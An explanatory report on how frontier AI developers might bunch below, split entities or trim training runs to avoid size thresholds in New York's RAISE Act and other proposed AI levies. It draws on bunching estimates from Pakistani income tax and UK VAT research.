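# Bunching, entity splitting and other gaming of size thresholds in levies on AI developers

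## Charges on AI developers and the size lines that trigger them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the largest scale of its time. Lawmakers mostly measure that scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Only a few companies work at that scale. California and New York have placed safety duties on them, and New York will also charge the biggest for the cost of supervision. A bill in the US House of Representatives contains a similar fee. Senator Bernie Sanders has drafted a tax that would give the federal government half of every large AI company.

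All of these charges start at a size threshold ("the line"), an amount of compute, revenue or spending above which a charge or duty applies. A company just under a line has a reason to stay there, and a company about to cross may split up or slow its growth. Economists have measured such reactions at lines in tax law and regulation. They can't yet do so for AI levies, because no charge under New York's law can fall due before 1 January 2027 and the other charges are not in effect. Any forecast of how AI developers will react must therefore be inferred from other industries.

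Lawmakers could avoid the problem by charging every developer, but they have two reasons to leave small firms out. The first is that these laws target catastrophes, and heavy training compute is a rough sign that a model could contribute to one. New York's statute defines a catastrophe by more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor, similarly said that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. The second reason is that a fixed fee takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $1 million fee is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50% for a start-up that takes in $2 million.

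### Notches, kinks and the ways around them

A company's incentive to stay below a size line depends on how the amount it owes changes there. At a notch, the total jumps. If every developer with revenue above $500 million owes $1 million, a company at exactly $500 million owes nothing, but one more dollar of revenue makes it owe the full $1 million. This fee is also a flat charge, because every company that pays it owes the same amount regardless of size. At a kink, only the rate on amounts above the line changes, so the total rises without a jump. If developers owe 0.1% of revenue above $500 million, a company with $501 million owes $1,000.

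Avoidance shows up in data as bunching, where more firms fall just below a threshold than there would be if sizes were distributed smoothly. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, twenty firms between $490 million and $500 million and only five between $500 million and $510 million would be a clear example.

Entity splitting means dividing one business into several legal entities so that each falls below the line. A developer with $800 million in revenue might put its consumer app in one company and its business sales in another, with $400 million each. Most of the measures below include a grouping rule to prevent this, which combines affiliates (roughly, entities under common control) before comparing them with the line. Staging means timing sales or training runs to stay below the line. A developer on course for $520 million in revenue this year could delay $30 million of December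 sales until January, or postpone the training run that would take its model past the compute line.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has the only enacted charge in this group. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had already agreed with the legislature to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

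The amended text, printed as Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), applies two tests. A company becomes a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or has started a training run intending to use that much compute. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million, from all lines of business, in the preceding calendar year. The revenue test matters for a young company that sells mainly AI, but it hardly matters for a frontier developer inside a big conglomerate, because the group passed $500 million long ago.

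Only large frontier developers pay. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". The Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, assesses them "in pro rata shares" to cover its expenses in administering the Act, including indirect costs. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the assessment as covering the cost of the disclosure duties, but the statute refers to the obligations imposed by the whole article, which also include incident reports and risk summaries. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and one that fails to pay on time faces a penalty equal to the assessment it owes. These penalties are surely a smaller threat to a company of this size than the ban on operating.

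"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the statute does not specify in proportion to what. The department could base each developer's share on revenue, training compute or the number of frontier models, or it could charge every developer an equal share. The size of the notch depends on which method it chooses.

In a hypothetical case, the department spends $10 million a year on the Act, five developers with joint revenue of $500 billion already pay, and a sixth has just passed $500 million in revenue. If the six split the cost equally, the newcomer owes about $1.7 million, the same as a company a hundred times its size. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the newcomer owes about $10,000, because it has $0.5 billion of the $500.5 billion total. Its charge still jumps from zero at the line, because its share counts the first $500 million of revenue too, but the jump is less than a hundredth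 of the jump under equal shares.

If a cost C is split equally and n developers already pay, the charge on a developer that crosses the line jumps by C/(n + 1). If the cost is split by revenue, the jump is C × L/(R + L), where L is the revenue at which the line is set and R is the existing payers' combined revenue. The jump under equal shares is large when there are few payers, as in frontier AI. Under revenue shares, it is small whenever the newcomer's revenue is small relative to that of the existing payers.

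It was unclear in early December 2026 whether the department had settled on a base. The Act allows the office that runs the scheme to adopt rules as needed. That office opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* mentions that large developers must pay assessments to fund oversight, but gives no base, rate or total. The sum to be shared is probably modest at first, because the office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

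The $500 million line also triggers duties beyond the charge. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must normally send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to report on new models and safety incidents. A company that stays under the line avoids both the charge and the cost of the heavier duties, and if the department divides its costs by revenue, avoiding the duties could easily save more.

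### The same lines without a fee, and other lines with one

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the same two size lines as New York's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in group revenue in the preceding calendar year. It took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It contains no fee or assessment, so the state pays for oversight itself. Developers that cross California's line take on duties close to New York's. Because the lines coincide, a company that grows past $500 million comes under both states' heavier rules at once.

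The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), keeps the compute line at 10^26. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, recalculated each month and including affiliates. A large frontier developer is one with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

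Because both conditions must hold, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million in revenue falls outside the large tier, however capable its models. It would not meet New York's revenue test either.

Large developers would pay a fee "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which deals only with registration and disclosure. As in New York, the text has no rule for dividing the cost among payers. The penalty for paying late is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty for failing to file.

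The bill would also require a review at least every two years and let a Commerce Department official raise any of its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Ruling out reductions is a strange choice for the compute threshold if training keeps getting more efficient, since a model of a given ability will then need fewer operations each year.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, made that point about efficiency in a policy framework published in June, and suggested that a capability test might eventually have to replace the compute line. For now, its proposal covers developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the two state laws. They must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because either amount is enough, the proposal would cover the laboratory with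 $3 billion of spending and hardly any sales, which the House bill misses, if it spent more than $1 billion of that in one year. The line is also harder to avoid, since a developer would have to hold down both revenue and spending. The framework sets no levy but includes ideas about who should pay for outside evaluation.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposed by Sanders in the U.S. Senate, would tax any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI business. The company would pay in new shares, issuing enough for the Treasury to hold 50% of its equity afterwards. A company with N shares outstanding would have to issue another N, which would halve each existing owner's stake. Later share issues would trigger a further tax on the new shares, so the owners could not dilute the government's stake.

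The draft's definition of AI business includes data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The compute threshold applies only to model companies, so a chip maker could owe the tax without training a model. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year to keep pace with training methods. The draft treats commonly controlled businesses as one when measuring receipts. It also requires companies with other lines of business to separate out their AI operations, and taxes only the separated company.

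This is by far the steepest notch in the group. If a company has AI receipts of exactly $200 million and a market value of $4 billion, one more dollar of sales costs its owners a stake worth $2 billion.

| Measure | Compute line | Size line | Charge | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 operations | Group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Pro rata share of the regulator's costs; no base in the statute | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
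| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Same as New York | None | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Fee to cover the cost of registration | House bill; no action after committee referral on the September record |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Same fee | Same bill |
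| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | No levy set | Company proposal |
| Sanders bill | At least 10^25 for model companies; none for data centres, chips or robotics | Yearly AI receipts above $200 million | New shares that give the Treasury 50% of equity | Draft text without a bill number |

Neither federal text is close to becoming law. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed nothing after the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. The published Sanders draft has blanks for the bill number and date of introduction. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, though members can reintroduce it.

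### What the money would pay for

New York's assessment and the House bill's fee recover the cost of supervision. The regulator's spending fixes the total, so if one developer gets below the threshold, the remaining payers cover its share, which gives them some reason to watch each other. The sums are also small relative to the payers' revenue. The Sanders tax is not tied to the cost of supervision. It would put the shares in a public fund and give a federal commission their voting rights. The fund would spend up to 5% of its average value a year on direct payments to residents and on needs such as health care and housing. A company would try much harder to avoid this tax than to avoid a regulator's fee, so evidence about one kind of charge should not be applied to the other without allowing for the difference in stakes.

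Even the charges that pay for oversight mostly fund administration. New York's charge will fund an office that registers developers, reads incident reports and, from 2028, publishes a yearly report. The state's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not fund those assessments. Supporters of a second version of the law want to add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

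The House bill does provide for independent evaluation, but not through its fee. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. Developers would pay these firms directly. Although these payments are not a levy, they give a company near the line the same reason to stay smaller, because they start at a given size. For very large developers, they may well be many times the registration fee.

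Anthropic's framework comes closest to a charge that would pay for evaluation itself. It would require covered developers to engage an independent evaluator. To keep evaluators from depending on the companies they judge, it suggests government funding or a common fund that the industry pays into. It does not specify how much each developer would contribute to such a fund, so, as under New York's statute, the shares could be equal or proportional.

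## What a developer gains by staying under the line

The case for expecting developers to game a size line rests on four premises:

1. The total that a developer owes jumps when it crosses the line.
2. The developer can move the quantity that the law measures, whether that is revenue, spending or training compute.
3. Staying under the line saves the developer more than it costs.
4. The authority cannot see the move, or cannot undo it.

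If all four conditions are true, a developer that cares about profit will stay under the threshold. It has no reason to do so if crossing costs nothing or the authority adds the missing revenue back.

Whether staying under the threshold saves a developer more than it costs depends on the charge, the profit on extra sales and the speed of growth, so it can largely be tested with arithmetic. The other premises depend on evidence about how regulators set their fees, how easily firms can shift sales or computation, and how often grouping rules and inspections catch them.

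### The range in which growth loses money

Suppose a law charges a flat amount F each year to any developer with revenue above R, and a developer keeps a share m of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. At exactly R, it owes nothing. At a higher revenue r, it earns m(r − R) more profit but owes F, so it is worse off than at R whenever r is between R and R + F/m. Economists call this range the dominated region, because a firm inside it would have kept more profit by staying at R.

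In an invented example, a regulator spends $12 million a year and six developers, including a newcomer, split the bill equally, so each owes $2 million. The newcomer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, so F/m is $10 million and the dominated region runs from $500 million to $510 million. If the newcomer's revenue doubles every year, it passes through that region in about ten days. A charge of $50 million would extend the region to $750 million, and the newcomer would take about seven months to pass through it.

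Some developers grow much faster than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. At that pace, a firm would cross the $10 million region in under two days and the $250 million region in about five weeks.

New York applies its line to a calendar year's revenue, so a growing firm can skip the dominated region. For example, a firm with yearly totals of $300 million, $600 million and $1.2 billion never lands in it. If a firm doubles its revenue every year, its first total above the line can fall anywhere between $500 million and $1 billion. If such firms start from arbitrary sizes, the chance of landing in the region is about 3% with the $2 million fee and 58% with the $50 million charge.

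A firm with revenue far above the threshold would lose money by staying under it. If its revenue was heading for $1 billion, holding it at $500 million would save $2 million in levy but give up $100 million of profit.

The general formula comes from Kleven and Waseem (2012), who studied Pakistan's income tax in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*. Crossing a cutoff there raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. The formula gives the width of the region as (ΔT + Δt × z) / (1 − t − Δt), where z is the cutoff, t is the tax rate below it, ΔT is any lump sum that starts at the cutoff and Δt is the rise in the rate on all income. With a lump sum alone, the width is ΔT divided by the share of each further rupee that the taxpayer keeps. For a firm, the profit margin takes the place of that share. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version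 of the paper, notes that nobody would remain in such a region if people could adjust without friction, though in practice many do.

The region is also a minimum, because Kleven and Waseem show that even a person who never reacted to tax rates would retreat from it, and that people who do react retreat from higher up. The range is similarly wider for a firm whose last customers are the most expensive to win. If its profit on extra sales falls steadily from 20% at the line to nothing at the size it would otherwise choose, giving up those sales costs half as much as it would at a constant 20% margin. The $2 million fee would then hold back a firm that was aiming for anything up to $520 million.

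Choosing the right margin is hard. The formula uses the profit on extra sales, and a developer that loses money overall may still make a substantial profit on each new subscription. Its owners may also value a sale at more than the profit it brings this year, because the customer may stay and because investors pay for growth. If an extra dollar of revenue is worth a full dollar to them, the region for a $2 million fee is only $2 million wide. If a price war cuts the margin to 5%, the region is $40 million wide. For a fast-growing AI company, the width is probably closer to $2 million.

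The Sanders tax would take half of a company's equity, so Δt is 0.5 and the region is $200 million wide, the same as the line. If a company's value is proportional to its AI receipts, its owners are worse off with receipts between $200 million and $400 million than they were at $200 million. A firm that doubles yearly would take a full year to grow through that range. The gain from waiting is smaller than this suggests, because investors who expect the company to cross the line next year will already value its shares lower.

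### Trimming a training run

New York charges only companies that exceed both its revenue and compute thresholds, so a developer with high revenue can still avoid the charge by keeping every model at or below 10^26 operations. This option matters most for a laboratory inside a conglomerate, which cannot get under the revenue threshold.

The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations is fairly easy to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the number of operations by a chip's actual speed, which is its peak speed times its utilisation, then converts the result into hours and multiplies by the hourly price of a chip. Nvidia's H800, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as the better-known H100. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of that peak, and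 $2 an hour, the run takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

Both of those inputs look optimistic for late 2026. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main training stage, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts advertised rates even higher than the transaction price, at $3.53 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs about $220 million at 35% utilisation and about $510 million at 15%.

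Other assumptions would raise or lower the $220 million estimate. Eight-bit arithmetic raises the peak speed by about half, which would bring the estimate down to roughly $145 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so each operation in that stage costs more. Developers that own their hardware also pay less than rental prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. The $220 million estimate is good enough for comparing a small cut with a large one.

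Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations. Cutting it by 1% brings it just under the line of 10^26. If the developer chose the size of the run sensibly, the last 1% of compute adds about as much to the model's value as it costs in chip time, so the cut leaves the developer about as well off before counting the levy.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value, and let K be the cost of the most profitable run. Shrinking that run to a fraction s of its size then costs the developer a net K × [ln(1/s) − (1 − s)]. For the 1% trim, K is $222 million and the net loss is about $11,000, far less than a $2 million fee. A developer that planned 10^27 operations would have to shrink its run tenfold, which would save $2 billion on chips but still leave it about $3.1 billion worse off. The assumption about value is crude, but any assumption of diminishing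 returns to compute gives the same pattern of a tiny loss for a trim and a huge one for a deep cut.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a trend in which the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. On that trend, cutting a run's compute by 1% sets a developer back less than two and a half days, and cutting it by a factor of ten sets it back about eighteen months. Few developers could charge frontier prices for a model that far behind its rivals.

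The cut needed to stay under the line also grows over time. If the developer follows the trend, its next run a year later will be 4.6 times as large, and it will have to cut that run by 78% to stay under. It also has to stay under on every run, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, with no expiry date.

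For these reasons, trimming a training run to stay under the line helps only developers that are about to cross it for the first time. The leaders have already crossed it. Epoch AI dated the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Smaller companies are too far below the line. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on all their research computing in the latest year they disclosed, and that final training runs took less than a quarter of it. A company would need a budget several times theirs before it had a run large enough to be worth trimming to stay under the line.

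### When one payer leaves

When a fee recovers a fixed cost, a developer that avoids it shifts its share to the others, which doesn't happen with an ordinary tax. In the invented example, six developers share $12 million. If one of them gets under the line, the other five each owe $2.4 million instead of $2 million, an increase of $400,000. The regulator still collects its $12 million, so it has less financial reason than a tax office would to pursue the missing firm.

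Rivals might respond by reporting the firm that left. New York makes this somewhat easier because its office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so competitors can see who is missing. But the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a rival can only take its suspicion to the state. A successful complaint is worth $2 million to the group but only $400,000 to the firm that makes it. If the lawyers and accountants cost $500,000, each rival will prefer to let another firm complain.

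The remaining firms could instead leave too. The first exit saves $2 million, the next saves $2.4 million, and the ones after that save $3 million and $4 million, because fewer firms are left to share the cost. In principle, the whole arrangement could collapse. That almost certainly wouldn't happen in frontier AI, because a developer with $20 billion in revenue can't get below the $500 million threshold at any sensible cost. One or two firms near the threshold might leave, and the largest developers could cover their share with little difficulty.

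Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue removes nearly all of this gain. If the other payers have joint revenue of $500 billion, a newcomer at the line owes about $12,000, so its dominated region is only about $60,000 wide. A firm whose revenue doubles every year crosses that region in an hour and a half, and if it stayed under the line, the others would pay almost nothing extra.

### The duties that start with the fee

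Few boards would rearrange their company's sales just to avoid a $2 million fee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $2 million in less than half an hour. Anthropic is nowhere near the line, and the fee would matter more to a company close to it. But even for a company with $500 million in revenue and a 20% margin, the fee is only 2% of profit.

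Large developers face reporting duties as well as the fee. Besides the framework and quarterly summaries that New York requires above $500 million, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in each new model's release report and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

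Crossing the line also exposes a developer to larger fines. The penalty clause lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer must also report safety incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to.

Fines under California's law, which has the same revenue line as New York's, can reach $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. The two states' rules overlap but differ in places. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a deadline for reporting safety incidents of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, so a company that crosses the line has to maintain procedures for both.

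The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would go further. A developer would have 90 days after first qualifying as large to write a framework and hire an outside auditor. It would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, and publish a redacted report. Breaking the bill's transparency rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

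Crossing the line therefore raises a developer's costs by the fee, the extra yearly cost of the duties, and the expected cost of penalties. The penalty cost is easy to overstate. A developer with a 5% chance of a $3 million fine should count $150,000, and one that expects to comply should count almost nothing.

The cost of the duties is much harder to estimate, and the closest published estimates concern another rule. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a federal proposal under President Biden that would have made developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report every quarter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security expected the survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about $34,000 at the hourly wage for lawyers in a California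 impact study that Rinehart also examined.

Industry groups called the estimate much too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of this is strong evidence, because the official figure covers only paperwork, the Pundi X figure comes from an executive whose company would not have to report, and the chatbots' answers were guesses.

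Outside audits probably cost more than reports, but there is no good estimate of their cost either. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list the costs to a developer as reviewers' fees, managers' attention, staff interviews and lawyers' time to control access to confidential documents. They point out that some of these costs are the same however narrow the review, so they burden smaller companies most. Such a cost works like a flat charge, and among developers over the line, it would be heaviest relative to their size for those just above it.

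But staying under the line saves a developer only the extra cost of the duties, and developers already do some of the required work. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. They also argue that outside reviews reassure customers and boards, which would offset part of what a developer spends. For a company that would have published a framework and hired a reviewer anyway, the duties add little beyond deadlines and legal risk.

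The table below applies the formula to several possible totals, assuming a $500 million line, a 20% margin and revenue that doubles every year. The $10 million and $50 million rows are invented.

| Yearly cost that starts at the line | Top of the dominated region | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (share of the fee by revenue) | $500.06 million | 1.5 hours |
| $2 million (equal share of the fee) | $510 million | 10 days |
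| $2.8 million (equal share plus the highest reporting estimate) | $514 million | 15 days |
| $10 million (fee plus costly audits) | $550 million | 50 days |
| $50 million | $750 million | 7 months |

The fee and duties together would have to cost about $41 million a year for the dominated region to cover six months of such a firm's growth. The published estimates for reporting are far lower. Audits and continuous outside verification might conceivably cost that much, but the House bill requires verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, and a higher line weakens the incentive to stay under it. Even if verification cost $50 million a year, the dominated region would end at $5.25 billion, and a firm that doubles yearly would grow past it in less than four weeks.

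## Bunching at tax and regulatory cutoffs

The formula for the dominated region gives the sizes at which a firm would do better to stop growing, but it doesn't show whether real firms do stop. Economists have tested this with tax records, because these cover thousands or even millions of payers on both sides of a threshold. Their main tool is the bunching estimator, which compares the number of payers at each size with the number there would be without the threshold.

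### How the estimator works

Nobody can observe how large firms would be without the line, so researchers infer it from firms that are too far away to react. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets out the procedure that Kleven and Waseem developed for Pakistan's income tax. The researchers sort taxpayers into narrow bins by income and count the people in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the line. The regression is

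c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + (a separate term for each left-out bin) + error

where c_j is the number of taxpayers in bin j, z_j is the income in that bin and p is the degree of the polynomial, which was five for Pakistan. The separate terms absorb the counts in the left-out bins, so those bins have no influence on the curve. The curve then gives an expected count for every bin, including those next to the line.

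The excess is the observed count minus the expected count, added up over the left-out bins below the line. The gap is the expected count minus the observed count, added up over the left-out bins above it. Researchers can usually see where the excess begins, but the gap has no clear end, because the missing taxpayers come from a wide range of incomes. Since everyone who moved below the line must have come from above it, researchers look for the upper limit that makes the gap as large as the excess. They start just above the line and raise the limit in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the two match. They then divide the excess by the expected number of taxpayers in one bin.

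In the invented example below, firms owe a flat charge of $20,000 once their revenue passes $10 million, and they keep 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The dominated region is therefore the first $100,000 of revenue above $10 million.

| Revenue | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.7–9.8 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $9.8–9.9 million | 100 | 120 | +20 |
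| $9.9–10.0 million | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| $10.0–10.1 million | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| $10.1–10.2 million | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| $10.2–10.3 million | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| $10.3–10.4 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |

There are 110 extra firms below the line and 110 missing above it. Each bin would normally hold 100 firms, so the bunching estimate is 1.1. A $110,000 range of revenue would normally contain 110 firms, so the excess is the same as if every firm within $110,000 above the line had moved down to it. Firms near the line therefore cut their revenue by roughly $110,000 on average.

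The method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the line, that the firms that moved came from one continuous range above the line, and that the share of firms that fail to react is about the same throughout that range. Waseem considers the third assumption much stronger than the other two.

Round numbers can also distort estimates of bunching. Lawmakers often set cutoffs at round numbers, and people with poor records often report round incomes. About 60% of self-employed filers in Pakistan reported their income in whole thousands of rupees. Kleven and Waseem dealt with this by studying the other 40% separately, and by comparing bunching at each cutoff with bunching at equally round numbers where the tax didn't change. The AI cutoffs of $500 million and 10^26 operations are round numbers too, and a company might well choose either as a target for reasons unrelated to the law.

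### Taxpayers who stay where they lose money

Taxpayers who remain in the dominated region must face some friction, such as not knowing about the cutoff or the trouble of rearranging their work. In the invented example, 40 of the expected 100 firms remain in the first bin above $10 million, so friction has kept 40% of them from moving below the cutoff. Without friction, bunching would rise from 1.1 to 1.1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.8.

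This correction is probably too small. Firms further above the threshold gain less by moving down to it, so smaller obstacles can stop them from moving. The share of firms that don't move should therefore rise with distance from the threshold, but the correction uses the share measured right next to it.

Kleven and Waseem studied about 4 million Pakistani tax returns for 2006 to 2009. At the 500,000-rupee cutoff, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees. At the four upper cutoffs they examined most closely, the excess number of people just below the cutoff, among self-employed people who didn't round their incomes, was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a 500-rupee bin. The shortage of people above each cutoff ended 35,000 to 40,000 rupees higher, so the most responsive people cut their reported income by about 10%.

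However, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed in the dominated regions did not respond, depending on the cutoff, and neither did about 90% of wage earners there. Correcting for friction makes the bunching estimates for the self-employed two to seven times as large.

Part of the friction was confusion. Filers had to enter both their income and the tax they owed on it, so the researchers could see who had got the tax wrong. In the dominated regions, 15–30% of people got it wrong, compared with 5–10% of those just below a cutoff. Filers also became less confused over time. Almost everyone who started in a dominated region had left it after three years, although new people kept arriving.

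A company with $500 million in revenue has lawyers and accountants who know where the threshold is. Its frictions are more likely to be contracts with customers and growth targets agreed with investors, which don't weaken as its staff learn the rules. The Pakistani percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many AI developers would stay in a dominated region.

### Companies at Britain's VAT line

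Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales. A registered business adds it to its prices, passes it on to the government and reclaims the VAT it paid on its own purchases. British businesses must register once their taxable turnover exceeds a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004/05 to £81,000 in 2014/15 and is now £90,000. A registered business must charge VAT on all its taxable sales, not only those above the threshold, so the threshold is a notch.

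In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues linked the VAT and corporation tax records of 968,353 companies over eleven years. They estimated bunching at 1.361, with a standard error of 0.202. Their bins were £1,000 wide, so the number of extra companies just below the registration threshold equalled the number normally found across £1,361 of turnover, or about 2% of the threshold. The true response is probably larger, because they had to take turnover from corporation tax records, where the definition differs slightly from the one used for VAT, and this spreads out the measured bunching.

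The gap above the VAT registration threshold was small, perhaps partly because many companies don't want to stay below it. On average, 43% of companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Registration benefits a company that buys a lot and sells mostly to other registered businesses, because it can reclaim the VAT on its purchases and its customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them.

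Liu and colleagues used this to predict which companies would bunch. Among companies that looked unlikely to volunteer, the bunching estimate was about 0.5 for the quarter in the industries that sell least to consumers and about 1.4 for the quarter in the industries that sell most to them. Among likely volunteers, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 and showed no pattern.

Something similar could happen with AI developers. A developer whose business customers want to see a safety framework recovers some of the cost of writing one, while a developer that sells a consumer app may recover very little. If so, the consumer app developer would have more reason to stay under New York's threshold.

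Newspapers often treat raw counts of firms as evidence of bunching. Eastern Eye's *Small businesses accused of curbing growth to avoid £90,000 VAT threshold* reported figures from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, showing more businesses just below the threshold and fewer moving into the £90,000 to £150,000 range. A weak economy could produce the same figures, since fewer firms would be growing. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the number of firms at each size with the expected number.

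*The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), by Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), forecast that the number of firms holding their turnover below the threshold would rise from 23,000 in 2017–18 to 44,000 in 2025–26, because the government had frozen the threshold at £85,000 while prices rose. It put the lost turnover at £110 million in 2017–18 and £350 million in 2025–26, or roughly £4,800 and £8,000 per firm. The government has since raised the threshold to £90,000, so the forecast for 2025–26 is probably too high. Either way, the sums are tiny for an economy of Britain's size. In a House of Lords debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Small Businesses* (2026), the minister Lord Livermore called bunching "an inevitable consequence" of having a threshold.

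#### Slower growth near the line

Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, followed companies over time, because a count of firms at one moment doesn't show whether they stay under the threshold for a few months or for good. Small firms tend to grow faster than larger ones whatever the tax rules, so comparing growth near the threshold with growth far from it would not isolate the threshold's effect. But the threshold moved nearly every year, so a company with £65,000 in turnover was closer to it in some years than in others. They used this to isolate the effect of distance from the threshold by comparing companies of the same size in different years.

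Growth began to slow about £22,000 below the VAT threshold. The average company grew by 7% a year. Near the threshold, growth was lower by up to 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or up to 3 according to its introduction. An earlier version, *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold Evidence for the UK* (2024), put the slowdown at about 1 point. The size of the slowdown evidently depends on the method. Companies didn't catch up after crossing the threshold, and growth was still slower £22,000 above it.

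The slowdown seems to come mostly from companies that never cross the threshold. When Liu and colleagues looked only at companies that started below the threshold and eventually passed it, they found no slowdown as those companies approached it. They warn that this comparison is biased towards finding no slowdown, because it excludes any company that stayed below the threshold permanently to avoid crossing it. Still, the result is consistent with some owners choosing to stay small while the rest carry on as before.

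### Finland and the cost of paperwork

A firm that crosses a VAT threshold must start paying the tax and filing returns. AI developers in New York will face a similar combination of a fee and reporting duties, so it matters which of the two keeps firms below a threshold. Finland changed the tax and the paperwork at different times, so researchers could separate their effects.

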